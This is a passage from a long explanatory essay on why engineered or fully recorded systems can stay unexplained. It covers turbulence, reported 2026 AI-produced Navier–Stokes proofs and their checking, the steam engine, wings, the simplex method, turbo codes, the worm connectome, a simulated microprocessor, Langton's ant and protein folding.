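The error is small for p = 2, which is why the −5/3 law works so well. Over a thousandfold range of eddy sizes, an exponent of 0.70 instead of 0.67 changes the average by only about a fifth. For p = 6, the true average at the smallest of these sizes is about four times (1000^0.2) what Kolmogorov's theory predicts. High powers depend mostly on rare, large differences in velocity, and real turbulence has more of these than the theory assumes because its small-scale motion is concentrated in bursts separated by quiet regions, a pattern called *intermittency*. Kolmogorov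 revised his theory in 1962 to allow for it, but the revision has an adjustable constant. In 1994 Zhen-Su She and Emmanuel Leveque proposed a formula that fits the measured exponents closely, but they had to assume what the most intense structures look like, and nobody has derived the exponents from the equations.

### What a full simulation costs

One could skip the theory and solve the equations on a computer, with enough grid points to capture the smallest eddies. Their size η depends on the viscosity and on ε, and the only combination of the two with units of length is (ν³/ε)^(1/4). Large eddies lose their energy in about the time they take to turn over, so ε is roughly U³/L. This gives

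L/η ≈ (UL/ν)^(3/4) = Re^(3/4)

A three-dimensional grid therefore needs about Re^(9/4) points. At Re = 10,000 that is 1,000 points in each direction, or 10⁹ in total. One snapshot of the velocity and pressure at every point, at eight bytes per number, takes 32 gigabytes. Following one turn of a large eddy takes about 1,000 time steps, or 10¹² point updates in total. At Re = 10⁷, which the wing of an airliner exceeds, the grid would have nearly 6 × 10¹⁵ points and a snapshot would fill 180 million gigabytes.

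Steven Orszag and Stuart Patterson ran the first full simulation of three-dimensional turbulence in 1972, with 32 points in each direction. P. K. Yeung's group has since used 32,768 in each direction, or 35 trillion points in total, on the Frontier supercomputer. Such simulations agree with experiments, so few physicists doubt that the equations are right. For about fifty years, researchers have been able to record the velocity at every point in a simulated turbulent flow at moderate Reynolds numbers, but these records have not produced a theory of intermittency.

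### When turbulence lasts in a pipe

Physicists have made better progress on the question Reynolds began with. At Reynolds numbers around 2,000, turbulence in a pipe occurs in patches called *puffs*, which drift downstream with smooth flow ahead of and behind them. A puff can last a long time and then suddenly disappear. As with the decay of a radioactive nucleus, the chance of this happening in the next minute does not depend on the puff's age. A puff can also split in two.

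In 2011 Kerstin Avila, David Moxey and colleagues compared how long puffs take to do each. Measuring time in units of the pipe's diameter divided by the average speed of the water, they fitted these formulas to experiments and simulations:

average time to die = exp(exp(0.005556 Re − 8.499))

average time to split = exp(exp(−0.003115 Re + 9.161))

A puff's time to die is about 2,500 units at Re = 1,900 and about 840,000 at Re = 2,000. Near Re = 2,040 it equals the time to split, and both are about 20 million units. Below that value, puffs usually die before they split, and the turbulence eventually disappears. Above it, they multiply faster than they die, so the turbulence lasts. At the critical value, a puff in the 2-centimetre pipe from before would travel some 400 kilometres before it was likely to die or split, so no one could have found that value by watching a pipe and waiting. If the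 question was when turbulence in a pipe sustains itself, the lag was 128 years.

Yves Pomeau had suggested in 1986 that this kind of transition might belong to a class that statistical physicists call *directed percolation*. Picture a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on may switch on a neighbour or go off, but a cell with no active neighbour never switches on by itself. Turbulence near the transition behaves similarly, since smooth flow becomes turbulent only when turbulence next to it spreads. Above a critical point, the fraction of cells that are on grows as

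(distance above the critical point)^β

with β about 0.276 in a row of cells and 0.58 on a flat sheet. These values do not depend on the details of the rule. In 2016 Grégoire Lemoult and colleagues measured 0.28 ± 0.03 for fluid between two cylinders, in a setup where turbulence could spread in only one direction. The same year Masaki Sano and Keiichi Tamai found 0.58 ± 0.03 in a wide, shallow channel.

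Pipes were harder because the waiting times were enormous. To get around this, Lemoult, Mukund Vasudevan and colleagues measured in 2024 how pairs of puffs affect each other and put the results into a simple model that they could run for much longer. The model showed directed percolation near the critical point. Slightly above that point, the puffs jam like cars in traffic, which the group confirmed in the pipe.

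This theory explains why the transition takes the form it does, but it is phenomenological. The double exponentials are fits, and nobody has obtained 2,040 from the Navier–Stokes equations except by simulating them.

### Whether solutions stay smooth

Mathematicians also ask whether, under the same equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly will always keep a smooth and finite velocity, or whether its velocity can become infinite at some moment. They call the second possibility *blow-up*. Jean Leray studied the question in 1934, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for solving each.

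A fluid's total energy is limited, but that limit alone does not rule out blow-up. Any solution without an outside force can be rescaled into another that is half the size, with the fluid moving twice as fast and the whole motion taking a quarter of the time. The new solution has 2² × (1/2)³ = 1/2 of the original energy, so repeating the rescaling gives smaller and faster motions that need less and less energy. Terence Tao constructed a modified version of the equations that keeps their energy balance but has solutions that blow up, so a proof that solutions of the original equations stay smooth would need to use more than energy.

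The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any of four statements. Two are that solutions always stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid, one for infinite space and one for space that repeats periodically. The other two are that solutions can break down in those spaces, and a mathematician proving either one may choose a smooth outside force.

### OpenAI's proof of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which proves that solutions can break down under such a force. For every viscosity, there is a smooth force, limited in space and time, that sets a still fluid moving and makes its highest speed grow without limit before t = 1, while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model produced the proof in 88 hours, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). They needed another 17 hours to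 write and check a version in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step of a proof.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have rewritten the 166-page proof for human readers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) constructs a swirling flow that speeds up as it collapses towards a point. This flow does not quite satisfy the equations, because some momentum is missing in a ring-shaped region around the axis. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) supplies the missing momentum by adding *pulses*, which are small, rapid ripples in the velocity with suitably chosen strengths and directions. A ripple averages out to zero, but the product of two of its components need not, so it can carry momentum. The swirl first amplifies each pulse, and then viscosity damps it. Further rounds of correction shrink the remaining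 error until it is smooth even at the moment of blow-up, and the remainder becomes the force f.

The highest speed in their version is at least

c(1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2)

where c is a positive constant and δ is a positive number below 1/200. Each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 100, this bound rises slightly more than tenfold.

### What others have checked by December 2026

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the Lean check gave mathematicians some confidence in the result. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled". Lei and Ren's rewriting is further support because the two specialists had to work through the construction in detail. They call the construction a major advance and claim no original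 contribution.

Even with the Lean check, someone has to confirm that the statement in the code matches the mathematical claim, and the code need not follow the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the code with the written proof and found several mismatches. At one step, for example, the written proof bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. At another, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other.

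That review is not complete. Știrile ProTV's *Un matematician a rezolvat o problemă veche de 160 de ani*, which relays a BBC report from after November, calls the proof a potential solution and says that people have not verified it as firmly as a more recent computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Before awarding its prize, the Clay Institute requires publication in a suitable journal, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance, according to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*. OpenAI has said it will not claim the money.

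The proof also leaves open whether an undisturbed fluid can blow up, which is what most people mean by the problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it. Part of the paper's proof depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

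### Why a proof would leave turbulence unexplained

If both proofs are correct, the equations allow an infinite speed in certain carefully arranged flows, but ordinary turbulence in a pipe or a tidal channel shows no sign of one. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that OpenAI's theorem does not cover flow next to a wall, so it does not apply to pipes. The equations also assume that the fluid cannot be compressed, so in a real fluid they would stop applying before the speed became infinite.

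The pulses in the proof show the gap most clearly. The momentum they carry is an average of products of fluctuations, like the Reynolds stress that causes the closure problem. But Lei and Ren choose the fluctuations to produce the stress they need, and an outside force absorbs the remaining error. A physicist has to find out which stress a real flow produces.

A proof that solutions always stay smooth would not have explained turbulence either. Mathematicians had such a proof for two dimensions by 1959, but physicists still study two-dimensional turbulence, which has its own cascades and closure problem.

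The methods might still help. Buckmaster told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations would probably yield new tools for complicated flows, and in time better models of turbulence. That depends on people understanding the proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano says he believes the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting, but that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". Lei and Ren have since done some of that rewriting.

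### Fluids and neural networks

The history of turbulence is strong evidence that knowing the equations does not by itself lead to a quick explanation. Kolmogorov's law came 58 years after Reynolds's experiment, the critical value for pipes came 128 years after it, and intermittency is still unexplained. The equations did help, because Kolmogorov's exact law and all the simulations depend on them.

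Deep learning even has a closure problem of its own. Suppose that a network has outputs f(xᵢ) on n training examples with correct answers yᵢ, and that it learns by very small steps to reduce the squared error. Its output on any example x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where K(x, xᵢ) measures how much learning from xᵢ changes the output on x. But K also changes during training, at a rate that depends on a quantity involving three examples, which changes at a rate that depends on one involving four. Jiaoyang Huang and Horng-Tzer Yau wrote out this endless series in 2019. K stays constant only in the infinitely wide networks whose neurons learn to detect nothing new, so for those the first equation is enough.

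Neural scaling laws resemble Kolmogorov's law in that both are power laws that hold across a wide range of sizes. Kolmogorov could find his exponent because the units of energy, length and time must match on both sides of his equation. The number of weights in a network has no units, so theorists cannot find the exponent α this way. They have to derive it from something else, probably the structure of the data.

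Universality helps in both fields. The value of β is the same for a row of imaginary cells and for fluid between cylinders, so physicists could learn about the fluid from the cells. Simon and colleagues hope that theorists can likewise learn about large networks from simple ones they can solve.

Universality may have different limits in turbulence and deep learning, though. Small eddies are nearly the same in a wind tunnel and a tidal channel because the cascade removes most traces of whatever stirred the fluid. A trained network is useful only because it retains a great deal about its data, so universal laws would leave out the ways a network trained on French novels must differ from one trained on chess games.

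## Whether building or recording a system explains it

People built neural networks and can also record them completely, so the two advantages need separate tests. Physicists studying a simulated flow have only the second, because they can record everything in it but nobody designed the fluid. Steam engines, wings, an algorithm and a family of error-correcting codes show how much building a system helps people explain it. To test how much a complete map or record helps, this section uses a worm, a computer chip and a simulated ant.

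### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht. In his speech he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He pointed out that alchemists had advanced metallurgy, dyeing and glassmaking even though their theories were wrong. He thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. One of his examples was batch normalization, and a year later Santurkar's group tested the usual explanation of it.

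Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied within days that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. The telescope came before optical theory, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory had already done damage by leading researchers to neglect neural networks, which lacked mathematical guarantees, for over a decade. Simon and colleagues also cite steam engines and aeroplanes, and add that thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engines and that aerodynamics helped people understand how birds fly.

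LeCun's rule has exceptions. James Clerk Maxwell predicted radio waves about twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced any, and physicists worked out how a nuclear chain reaction would behave before they built a reactor. The rule also covers only which comes first, so it can't be used to estimate how long an explanation will take. Johannes Kepler explained how telescopes form images only three years after the first ones appeared, in 1611, while the steam engine took over a century to explain.

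### Steam engines and wings

Thomas Newcomen's engine began pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. People of the time could follow this because natural philosophers had studied air pressure since the 1640s, but they did not know how much work an engine could get from a given amount of heat. Over the next century engineers raised the efficiency from under 1 percent to several percent without knowing whether it had a limit.

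Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that there is one. He imagined an engine that can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold condenser up to the hot boiler. Suppose that some other engine got more work from the same heat between the same two temperatures. It could drive the reversible engine backwards, which would put all the heat back in the boiler, and there would still be work left over. That would be a perpetual motion machine, so no engine can do better than the reversible one, whatever it runs on. In modern form the greatest possible efficiency is

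1 − Tc/Th

where Th and Tc are the temperatures of the boiler and the condenser, measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 373 K and a condenser at 313 K, the limit is 16 percent. If steam under pressure raises the boiler to 453 K, the limit is 31 percent.

Carnot could not have written this formula, because he thought of heat as a fluid that passes through an engine undiminished. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of work produces. Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and Lord Kelvin in 1851 then rebuilt the theory on the principle that an engine turns part of its heat into work. The lag is 112 years counting to Carnot's argument, or 138 counting to Clausius's theory. Builders could take an engine apart whenever they liked, but examining its parts would not have led them to the concept of energy. Some of the delay also came from lack of interest, since hardly anyone was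 asking Carnot's question for much of that time.

The aeroplane fits LeCun's rule less well. Martin Kutta published a calculation of the lift on a curved wing in 1902, the year before Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew under power, although the brothers did not use it. For each metre of a very long wing, the lift is

L = ρVΓ

where ρ is the density of the air, V is the speed of the wing and Γ, the *circulation*, measures how much faster the air moves over the wing than under it. The equations for a fluid without friction allow any value of Γ, including zero. Kutta picked the one for which the air leaves the wing's sharp rear edge smoothly. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl supplied the physics behind that kind of choice. Friction is negligible in most of the air, but it matters in a thin *boundary layer* next to the surface, and it stops the air from whipping around the sharp edge. Physicists had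 possessed the equations for a fluid with friction for 59 years by then. They lacked the idea of using them only where friction counts.

The Wrights also found a regularity that they could not derive. In 1901 they tested model wings in a homemade wind tunnel and found that long, narrow ones gave more lift for their drag, so they lengthened the wings of their next glider from 22 feet to 32. Prandtl's theory of 1918 explained why. Air escapes around the tips from the high pressure below to the low pressure above, and the swirl that it leaves behind costs the wing a drag of at least

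D = 2L²/(πρV²b²)

where L is now the total lift and b is the span. For the same lift at the same speed, going from 22 feet to 32 cuts this drag by about half. That lag was 17 years.

### An algorithm that runs faster than it should

Nobody designs the algorithm inside a trained network, but George Dantzig designed every step of the *simplex method* in 1947.

The simplex method solves *linear programs*, such as choosing how many loaves of each kind a bakery should make to earn the most with limited flour and oven time. With d quantities to choose, each limit cuts away part of a d-dimensional space, and the choices that satisfy all the limits form a solid with flat faces. If there is a best choice, it can be found at a corner. The method starts at one corner and moves along edges to better ones until no neighbouring corner is better.

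In practice, the number of moves the simplex method makes between corners grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a slightly squashed cube on which a standard version of the method visits every corner. A cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners. For 50 variables that is about 10¹⁵, which would take 36 years to visit at a million moves a second. Other researchers found similarly slow cases for almost every rule for choosing the next corner. Even so, the method was the most popular way to solve linear programs.

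Mathematicians first tried to explain the simplex method's speed by studying random problems, and by the early 1980s several had proved that it is fast on average for various kinds of random problem. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, doubted that this explained much, because the problems people actually solve look nothing like random ones.

They proposed a compromise. Let an adversary pick the worst problem x he can find, then add a little random noise to its numbers, and measure the average running time T over the noise. The *smoothed complexity* is

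max over x of E[T(x + σg)]

where g is the random noise, σ sets its size and E means the average. If σ is zero, this is the worst case. If σ is so large that the noise drowns the problem, it is the average case. A made-up example shows why a small σ can make a large difference. Suppose that an algorithm takes 1 second on every input, except in a range 10⁻⁹ wide where it takes a million. The worst case is a million seconds. Noise that spreads the input evenly over a range 10⁻³ wide lands in the bad range with a probability of one in a million, so even if the adversary aims straight at it, the average time is about 2 seconds. The name comes from this picture, according to a later survey, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*: one blurs the graph of running times and takes the highest peak that remains.

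Spielman and Teng proved that the smoothed complexity of one version of the simplex method is polynomial, meaning that it grows as fixed powers of the problem's size and of 1/σ and not exponentially. The powers were enormous. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, give the original bound as σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶, where n is the number of limits. With 100 limits, the last factor alone is 10¹⁷². They brought the bound down to

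σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4)

apart from a constant, and proved that no version of the method can do substantially better in its dependence on σ. Even so, d^(11/4) is about 300,000 for 100 variables, and they still call it a major challenge to explain why the number of moves grows only in proportion to the problem.

Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, argue that the noise is the wrong model of real data. In most real linear programs, fewer than one number in a thousand is nonzero, but the noise changes all the zeros. If it leaves the zeros alone, a common version of the method is still very slow on Klee and Minty's cube. Smoothed analysis also suggests that less precise data should make the method faster, while software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as they can. And the numbers in real programs depend on one another in ways that independent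 noise destroys. In one well-known test problem, randomly changing some of the numbers in a single limit by 0.1 percent makes the original solution break that limit by an average of 150 percent.

For their alternative, Bach and colleagues read textbooks, manuals and source code, interviewed developers, and found that working programs differ from the method on paper. For example, the programs accept solutions that slightly break a limit. Bach and colleagues prove that a version of the method with such features finishes in polynomial time on suitably scaled problems. If they are right, details that theorists had dismissed as programmers' tricks are part of the explanation.

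The anomaly dates from 1972, when the simplex method was shown to take exponential time in the worst case. Smoothed analysis came 29 years later, and Bach and colleagues, who take a stricter view, still considered it an incomplete explanation in 2025. Researchers could have printed out every step the algorithm took since 1947, but they lacked mathematics for describing the problems people use it to solve. Deep learning theorists have much the same difficulty describing photographs and sentences.

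### Turbo codes

A code from 1993 shows that a surprising result in an engineered system can be explained quickly. Claude Shannon had proved in 1948 that every noisy channel has a minimum power at which a transmitter can send messages at a given rate with almost no errors, but he did not show how to build a practical code that reaches it. The 1993 code, by Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima, needed about 0.7 decibels, or 17 percent, more power than the minimum. Many specialists did not believe the result until they had reproduced it.

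The transmitter sends the message with two sets of check digits, computing the second set from a shuffled copy of the message. The receiver has a decoder for each set. The first decoder estimates how likely each digit is to be a 1 and passes its estimates to the second, which improves them and passes them back. They repeat this for several rounds.

In 1996 Sergio Benedetto and Guido Montorsi showed that the shuffling matters because it means the two sets of checks rarely miss the same error. Two years later Robert McEliece, David MacKay and Jung-Fu Cheng recognised the exchange between decoders as a case of *belief propagation*, a method that Judea Pearl had developed in the 1980s for reasoning with probabilities. By 2001 engineers had charts for predicting the noise level at which the exchange fails. The lag was between three and eight years, depending on which of these results counts as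 the explanation. Nobody has a general proof that the exchange finds the best answer.

Theorists already had most of what they needed, including Pearl's method and Shannon's limit, which defined perfect performance. Deep learning has no equivalent limit for language, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model of English text could reach.

### The worm's wiring

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections between these neurons. They had spent years slicing worms, photographing the slices with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from one slice to the next. They found about 5,000 chemical *synapses*, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.

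The map was useful even before it was published in full. In 1985, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it, along with a laser that kills single neurons, to identify the circuit that makes the worm back away from a touch on the head. But forty years later, biologists still cannot predict from the map alone how activity will spread through the worm's nervous system, let alone what the worm will do next.

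In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues tested how well the map predicts activity. They used light to switch on one neuron at a time and measured the others' responses, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from what they had predicted from the wiring. Part of the difference came from neuropeptides, molecules that drift between neurons without a synapse and so don't appear in a map of synapses. In a follow-up first posted in December 2024, Sophie Dvali and colleagues grouped the neurons by how strongly they signal to each other. Outside the feeding organ, these groups did not match the groups in the wiring.

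The worm is weak evidence against the value of observability, though doubters often cite it, because biologists were missing data. Besides the signals that travel without a synapse, the map leaves out how each synapse affects the next neuron. In a neural network, the weights would show that effect.

### A chip that neuroscientists could record completely

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, as a neuroscientist would study a brain, but without the problem of missing data. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and could record every transistor and wire. They could also check each conclusion,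 because engineers already know how the chip works.

They first disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference, but 186 were each necessary for exactly one game. These transistors form parts of simple circuits, such as ones that add two digits, and a given game happens to need some of these circuits to start, so a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs isn't specialized for that game.

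Other methods misled in similar ways. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. Transistor activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms much like a brain's, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of how regions influence one another identified some connections correctly, but for *Pitfall* it missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, influences the chip's other registers. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these correctly matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but this explained little about how the chip computes.

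Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods would have failed however much data they had. Interpretability researchers use methods similar to some of these when they switch off neurons or search for images that activate them. But the experiment was harder than necessary. The chip only ever started games, and Jonas and Kording say the results would have meant more if they had controlled which instructions it was running. They add that if they had known processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. Nanda's group did roughly this with its grokking network, which performed a single known task, and found the mechanism. The chip experiment therefore suggests that a complete record is enough only for someone who already has some idea what to look for.

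### An ant with two rules

Langton's ant, which the computer scientist Christopher Langton introduced in 1986, is simpler than any chip. It moves on an endless grid of white and black squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then flips the square's colour and moves forward one square.

On an all-white grid, the ant makes symmetrical patterns for about 500 steps and then wanders erratically until about step 10,000. It then repeats a 104-step cycle for ever, moving two squares diagonally each time and leaving a stripe called the *highway*. Simulations from other starting patterns end the same way if all but finitely many squares begin the same colour. Etse (2026), in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?*, notes that nobody has proved that this always happens.

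In 1992, Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy proved the best-known theorem about the ant, which is that it cannot stay in a finite area forever. The ant turns at every step, so it moves alternately along rows and columns, and it enters any given square either always along the row or always along the column. Suppose it stayed in a finite area forever. Because its moves are reversible, it would have to repeat the same cycle and keep returning to every square it visits. Consider the top square it visits in the leftmost column it reaches. If the ant enters this square along the row, it comes from the right and has to turn down each time, because the square above is outside the area. But each visit flips the square's colour, so on the next visit the ant turns up and leaves the area. The same argument works if it enters along the column.

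The theorem shows that the ant eventually leaves any finite region, but not how. In *Ants on the highway*, Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao (2024) ran at least 100 million simulations of the ant from random patterns of 11 by 11 squares, and it reached the highway every time. These runs covered a tiny fraction of the 2¹²¹ (about 3 × 10³⁶) possible patterns. They also studied ants with more colours. One of these usually builds the same highway, but it has others so rare that they turned up in only a few of every billion runs that reached a highway. Gajardo and colleagues think the original ant might have equally rare exceptions. In *Sideways on the highways*, Lutfalla (2025) found a six-colour ant that builds a highway from some patterns and an ever-growing rectangle from others. A proof that the original ant always builds a highway would therefore have to use something particular to its rule.

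The problem is hard partly because the ant can compute. Its path can evaluate any logical circuit, given the right starting pattern. On a suitable infinite background it can simulate any computer program, so no general method can answer every question about where it goes. This doesn't rule out a proof, because the conjecture concerns only finite patterns. *Complexity of Langton's Ant* points out that if the conjecture is true, anyone can answer a question about such a pattern by running the ant until the highway appears.

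The ant is fully observable, but the field lacks mathematics that connects its rule to its long-run behaviour. Mathematicians may also lack interest, since the ant has no practical use and few of them work on it.

### What was missing

| Case | Start of the lag | Explanation | Lag in years | Main missing ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712 | 1824 or 1850 | 112 or 138 | The concept of energy, and interest |
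| Long wings | 1901 | 1918 | 17 | Concepts of how air flows around a wing |
| Simplex method | 1972 | 2001, incomplete | 29, or still open | Mathematics for realistic problems |
| Turbo codes | 1993 | 1996–2001 | 3–8 | Little, since the theory mostly existed |
| *C. elegans* | 1986 | None | 40, still open | Data |
| Microprocessor | None, since its designers understood it | – | – | Concepts, for the methods tested |
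| Langton's ant | 1986 | None | 40, still open | Mathematics, and perhaps interest |

The starting dates are rough, and the lags are not a fair sample because people remember some of these cases for being slow. The last column is more useful. Full observability supplies data, which was the main shortage only for the worm. It can also help people find a concept, as the Wrights' wind tunnel helped them find the right wing shape before Prandtl explained it, but the mathematics can still remain undone for decades, as it did for the simplex method and the ant.

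Building a system helped most in explaining it when the builders worked from a theory that already covered it. The designers of the 6502 understood adders before they drew one, and the inventors of turbo codes were aiming at Shannon's limit. Newcomen had a theory of air pressure but none of heat, and building his engine did not produce one. Anyone who expects deep learning to be explained quickly because people built it therefore needs to show that its builders have more than a recipe for training. Rahimi complained that they did not, and LeCun conceded this when he replied that theory usually comes later.

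## Protein folding: prediction before explanation

LeCun's rule that devices usually come before their theory also fits AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind. In 2020 it predicted protein shapes far more accurately than any earlier method, although biologists still cannot say how a protein reaches its shape. They disagree about whether AlphaFold 2 solved the protein folding problem, partly because the term covers several questions.

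### One chain, three questions

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds. A gene specifies their order, the protein's *sequence*. In water the chain usually folds into a compact shape, its *native structure*, which largely determines what the protein can do. In 1958 John Kendrew's group published the first structure of a compact protein and remarked on how complicated and asymmetrical it was.

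In *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, Dill and MacCallum (2012) divide the problem into three questions. What physical code relates a protein's amino acid sequence to its structure? How can the chain find that structure so fast? Can a computer predict the structure from the sequence?

### Anfinsen's ribonuclease

Christian Anfinsen's group worked on the first question with ribonuclease, an enzyme that cuts up RNA. Four bonds between pairs of sulphur atoms help hold its chain in place. The group unfolded the enzyme with urea and broke the four bonds. They removed the urea and left the enzyme in air, so that oxygen could re-form the bonds. The enzyme recovered its full activity, according to *Inactivation and reactivation of ribonuclease A studied by computer simulation*. The eight sulphur atoms can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways, so if they paired at random, fewer than 1 percent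 of the chains would get all four bonds right.

Anfinsen concluded that a protein's amino acid sequence alone determines its structure, and that the native structure is the arrangement with the lowest free energy. *An Outlook on the Complexity of Protein Morphogenesis in Health and Disease* (2022) dates the folding problem to a September 1961 paper by Anfinsen's group.

*The Anfinsen Dogma* reports a repeat of the experiment in which air alone did not restore the enzyme's full activity. The enzyme also needs a solution that lets wrong bonds break and form again. This corrects the textbook story but not Anfinsen's conclusion, because the solution contains no information about which atoms belong together. Anfinsen himself had used a chemical that lets bonds rearrange in this way to turn a mixture of wrongly bonded forms into the native enzyme. Proteins that switch between two structures are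 a more serious exception. Biologists have studied nearly 100 of them, and *Fold-switching proteins* cites an estimate that up to 4 percent of proteins with known structures may switch this way.

The experiments showed that a code exists but not what it is. Some of the forces are well known, such as those that tend to put amino acids that avoid water inside the protein and those that attract it on the surface. Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Proteins Fold?*, say that this is necessary but not enough, and that almost seven decades of work have produced no general rules. They contrast proteins with RNA, whose building blocks pair up in simple ways to form short helices. Those helices account for most of the energy, so biologists can work them out first and then how they pack together. In a protein, the stability of a helix depends strongly on what surrounds it in the finished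 structure, so biologists can't work out the helices before the overall structure.

### Levinthal's arithmetic

In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find its native structure by trying every shape. The usual version of his argument supposes that a chain has 100 bonds and that each can take three positions. That gives 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes. A chain that tried 10¹³ shapes a second would get through about 3 × 10²⁰ a year, so trying them all would take

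(5 × 10⁴⁷)/(3 × 10²⁰) ≈ 10²⁷ years

The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Real proteins fold in anything from microseconds to hours, according to *Life in Phases*.

This became known as Levinthal's paradox, although Levinthal took it as proof that proteins must follow definite pathways rather than search at random. Rose, in *Protein folding*, calls it a back-of-the-envelope conundrum. It is an anomaly only if one assumes a random search, but for years nobody had a simple calculation showing how much guidance a chain would need.

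Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, supplied one. They borrowed an illustration from the biologist Richard Dawkins. A monkey typing at random would need about 10⁴⁰ keystrokes to produce a particular 28-character line from *Hamlet*, but only a few thousand if every correct letter stayed in place. The bonds in a protein don't lock in place like that, so Zwanzig and his co-authors let correct bonds go wrong again, but gave each wrong bond a small energy penalty U. The average time to get all N bonds right is then about

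(1 + K)^N / (Nr), with K = 2 exp(−U/kT)

where r is the rate at which a correct bond goes wrong and kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. The 2 is there because each bond has two wrong positions. They assumed that a wrong bond corrects itself about 10⁹ times a second, which makes r equal to K × 10⁹.

Without a penalty, K is 2, and a chain of 100 bonds needs nearly 10²⁹ years. (This is longer than in the first calculation because the assumed rate is slower.) With a penalty of 2kT, K falls to 0.27 and the time is

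1.27¹⁰⁰ / (100 × 2.7 × 10⁸) ≈ 1 second

With a penalty of 3kT, the folding time is a microsecond or two. Such a small bias is enough because the formula raises 1 + K to the hundredth power.

Zwanzig and colleagues did not expect their model to be directly useful for real proteins. It assumes that the bonds are independent and that each is biased toward its correct position. A folding code would have to explain that bias. So the model shows that a protein can fold quickly, but not how any particular protein does.

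### Funnels and foldons

Peter Wolynes, José Onuchic, Ken Dill and others developed a more general account from the late 1980s on. They pictured each possible shape of the chain as a point on a surface, with the height at that point representing the shape's energy. The surface is like a funnel. It is wide at the top because there are many loose, high-energy shapes, and it narrows toward the native structure at the bottom. Thermal motion jostles the chain at random, but on average the chain moves downhill, and different molecules of the same protein can take different routes. The funnel's sides are rough, so a chain can get stuck in a hollow on the way down.

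By 1997 this had changed how specialists saw the problem. Karplus (1997) reported in *The Levinthal paradox* that the idea of a bias towards the native state had replaced Levinthal's random search, and that specialists no longer needed to assume a specific pathway.

Even so, Dill and MacCallum wrote 15 years later that the field was "still missing a 'folding mechanism'", meaning a general principle that derives the course of folding from the sequence and the surrounding conditions. It would have to explain in advance why one protein folds faster than another or by a different route, not just describe what happened to one protein in one experiment.

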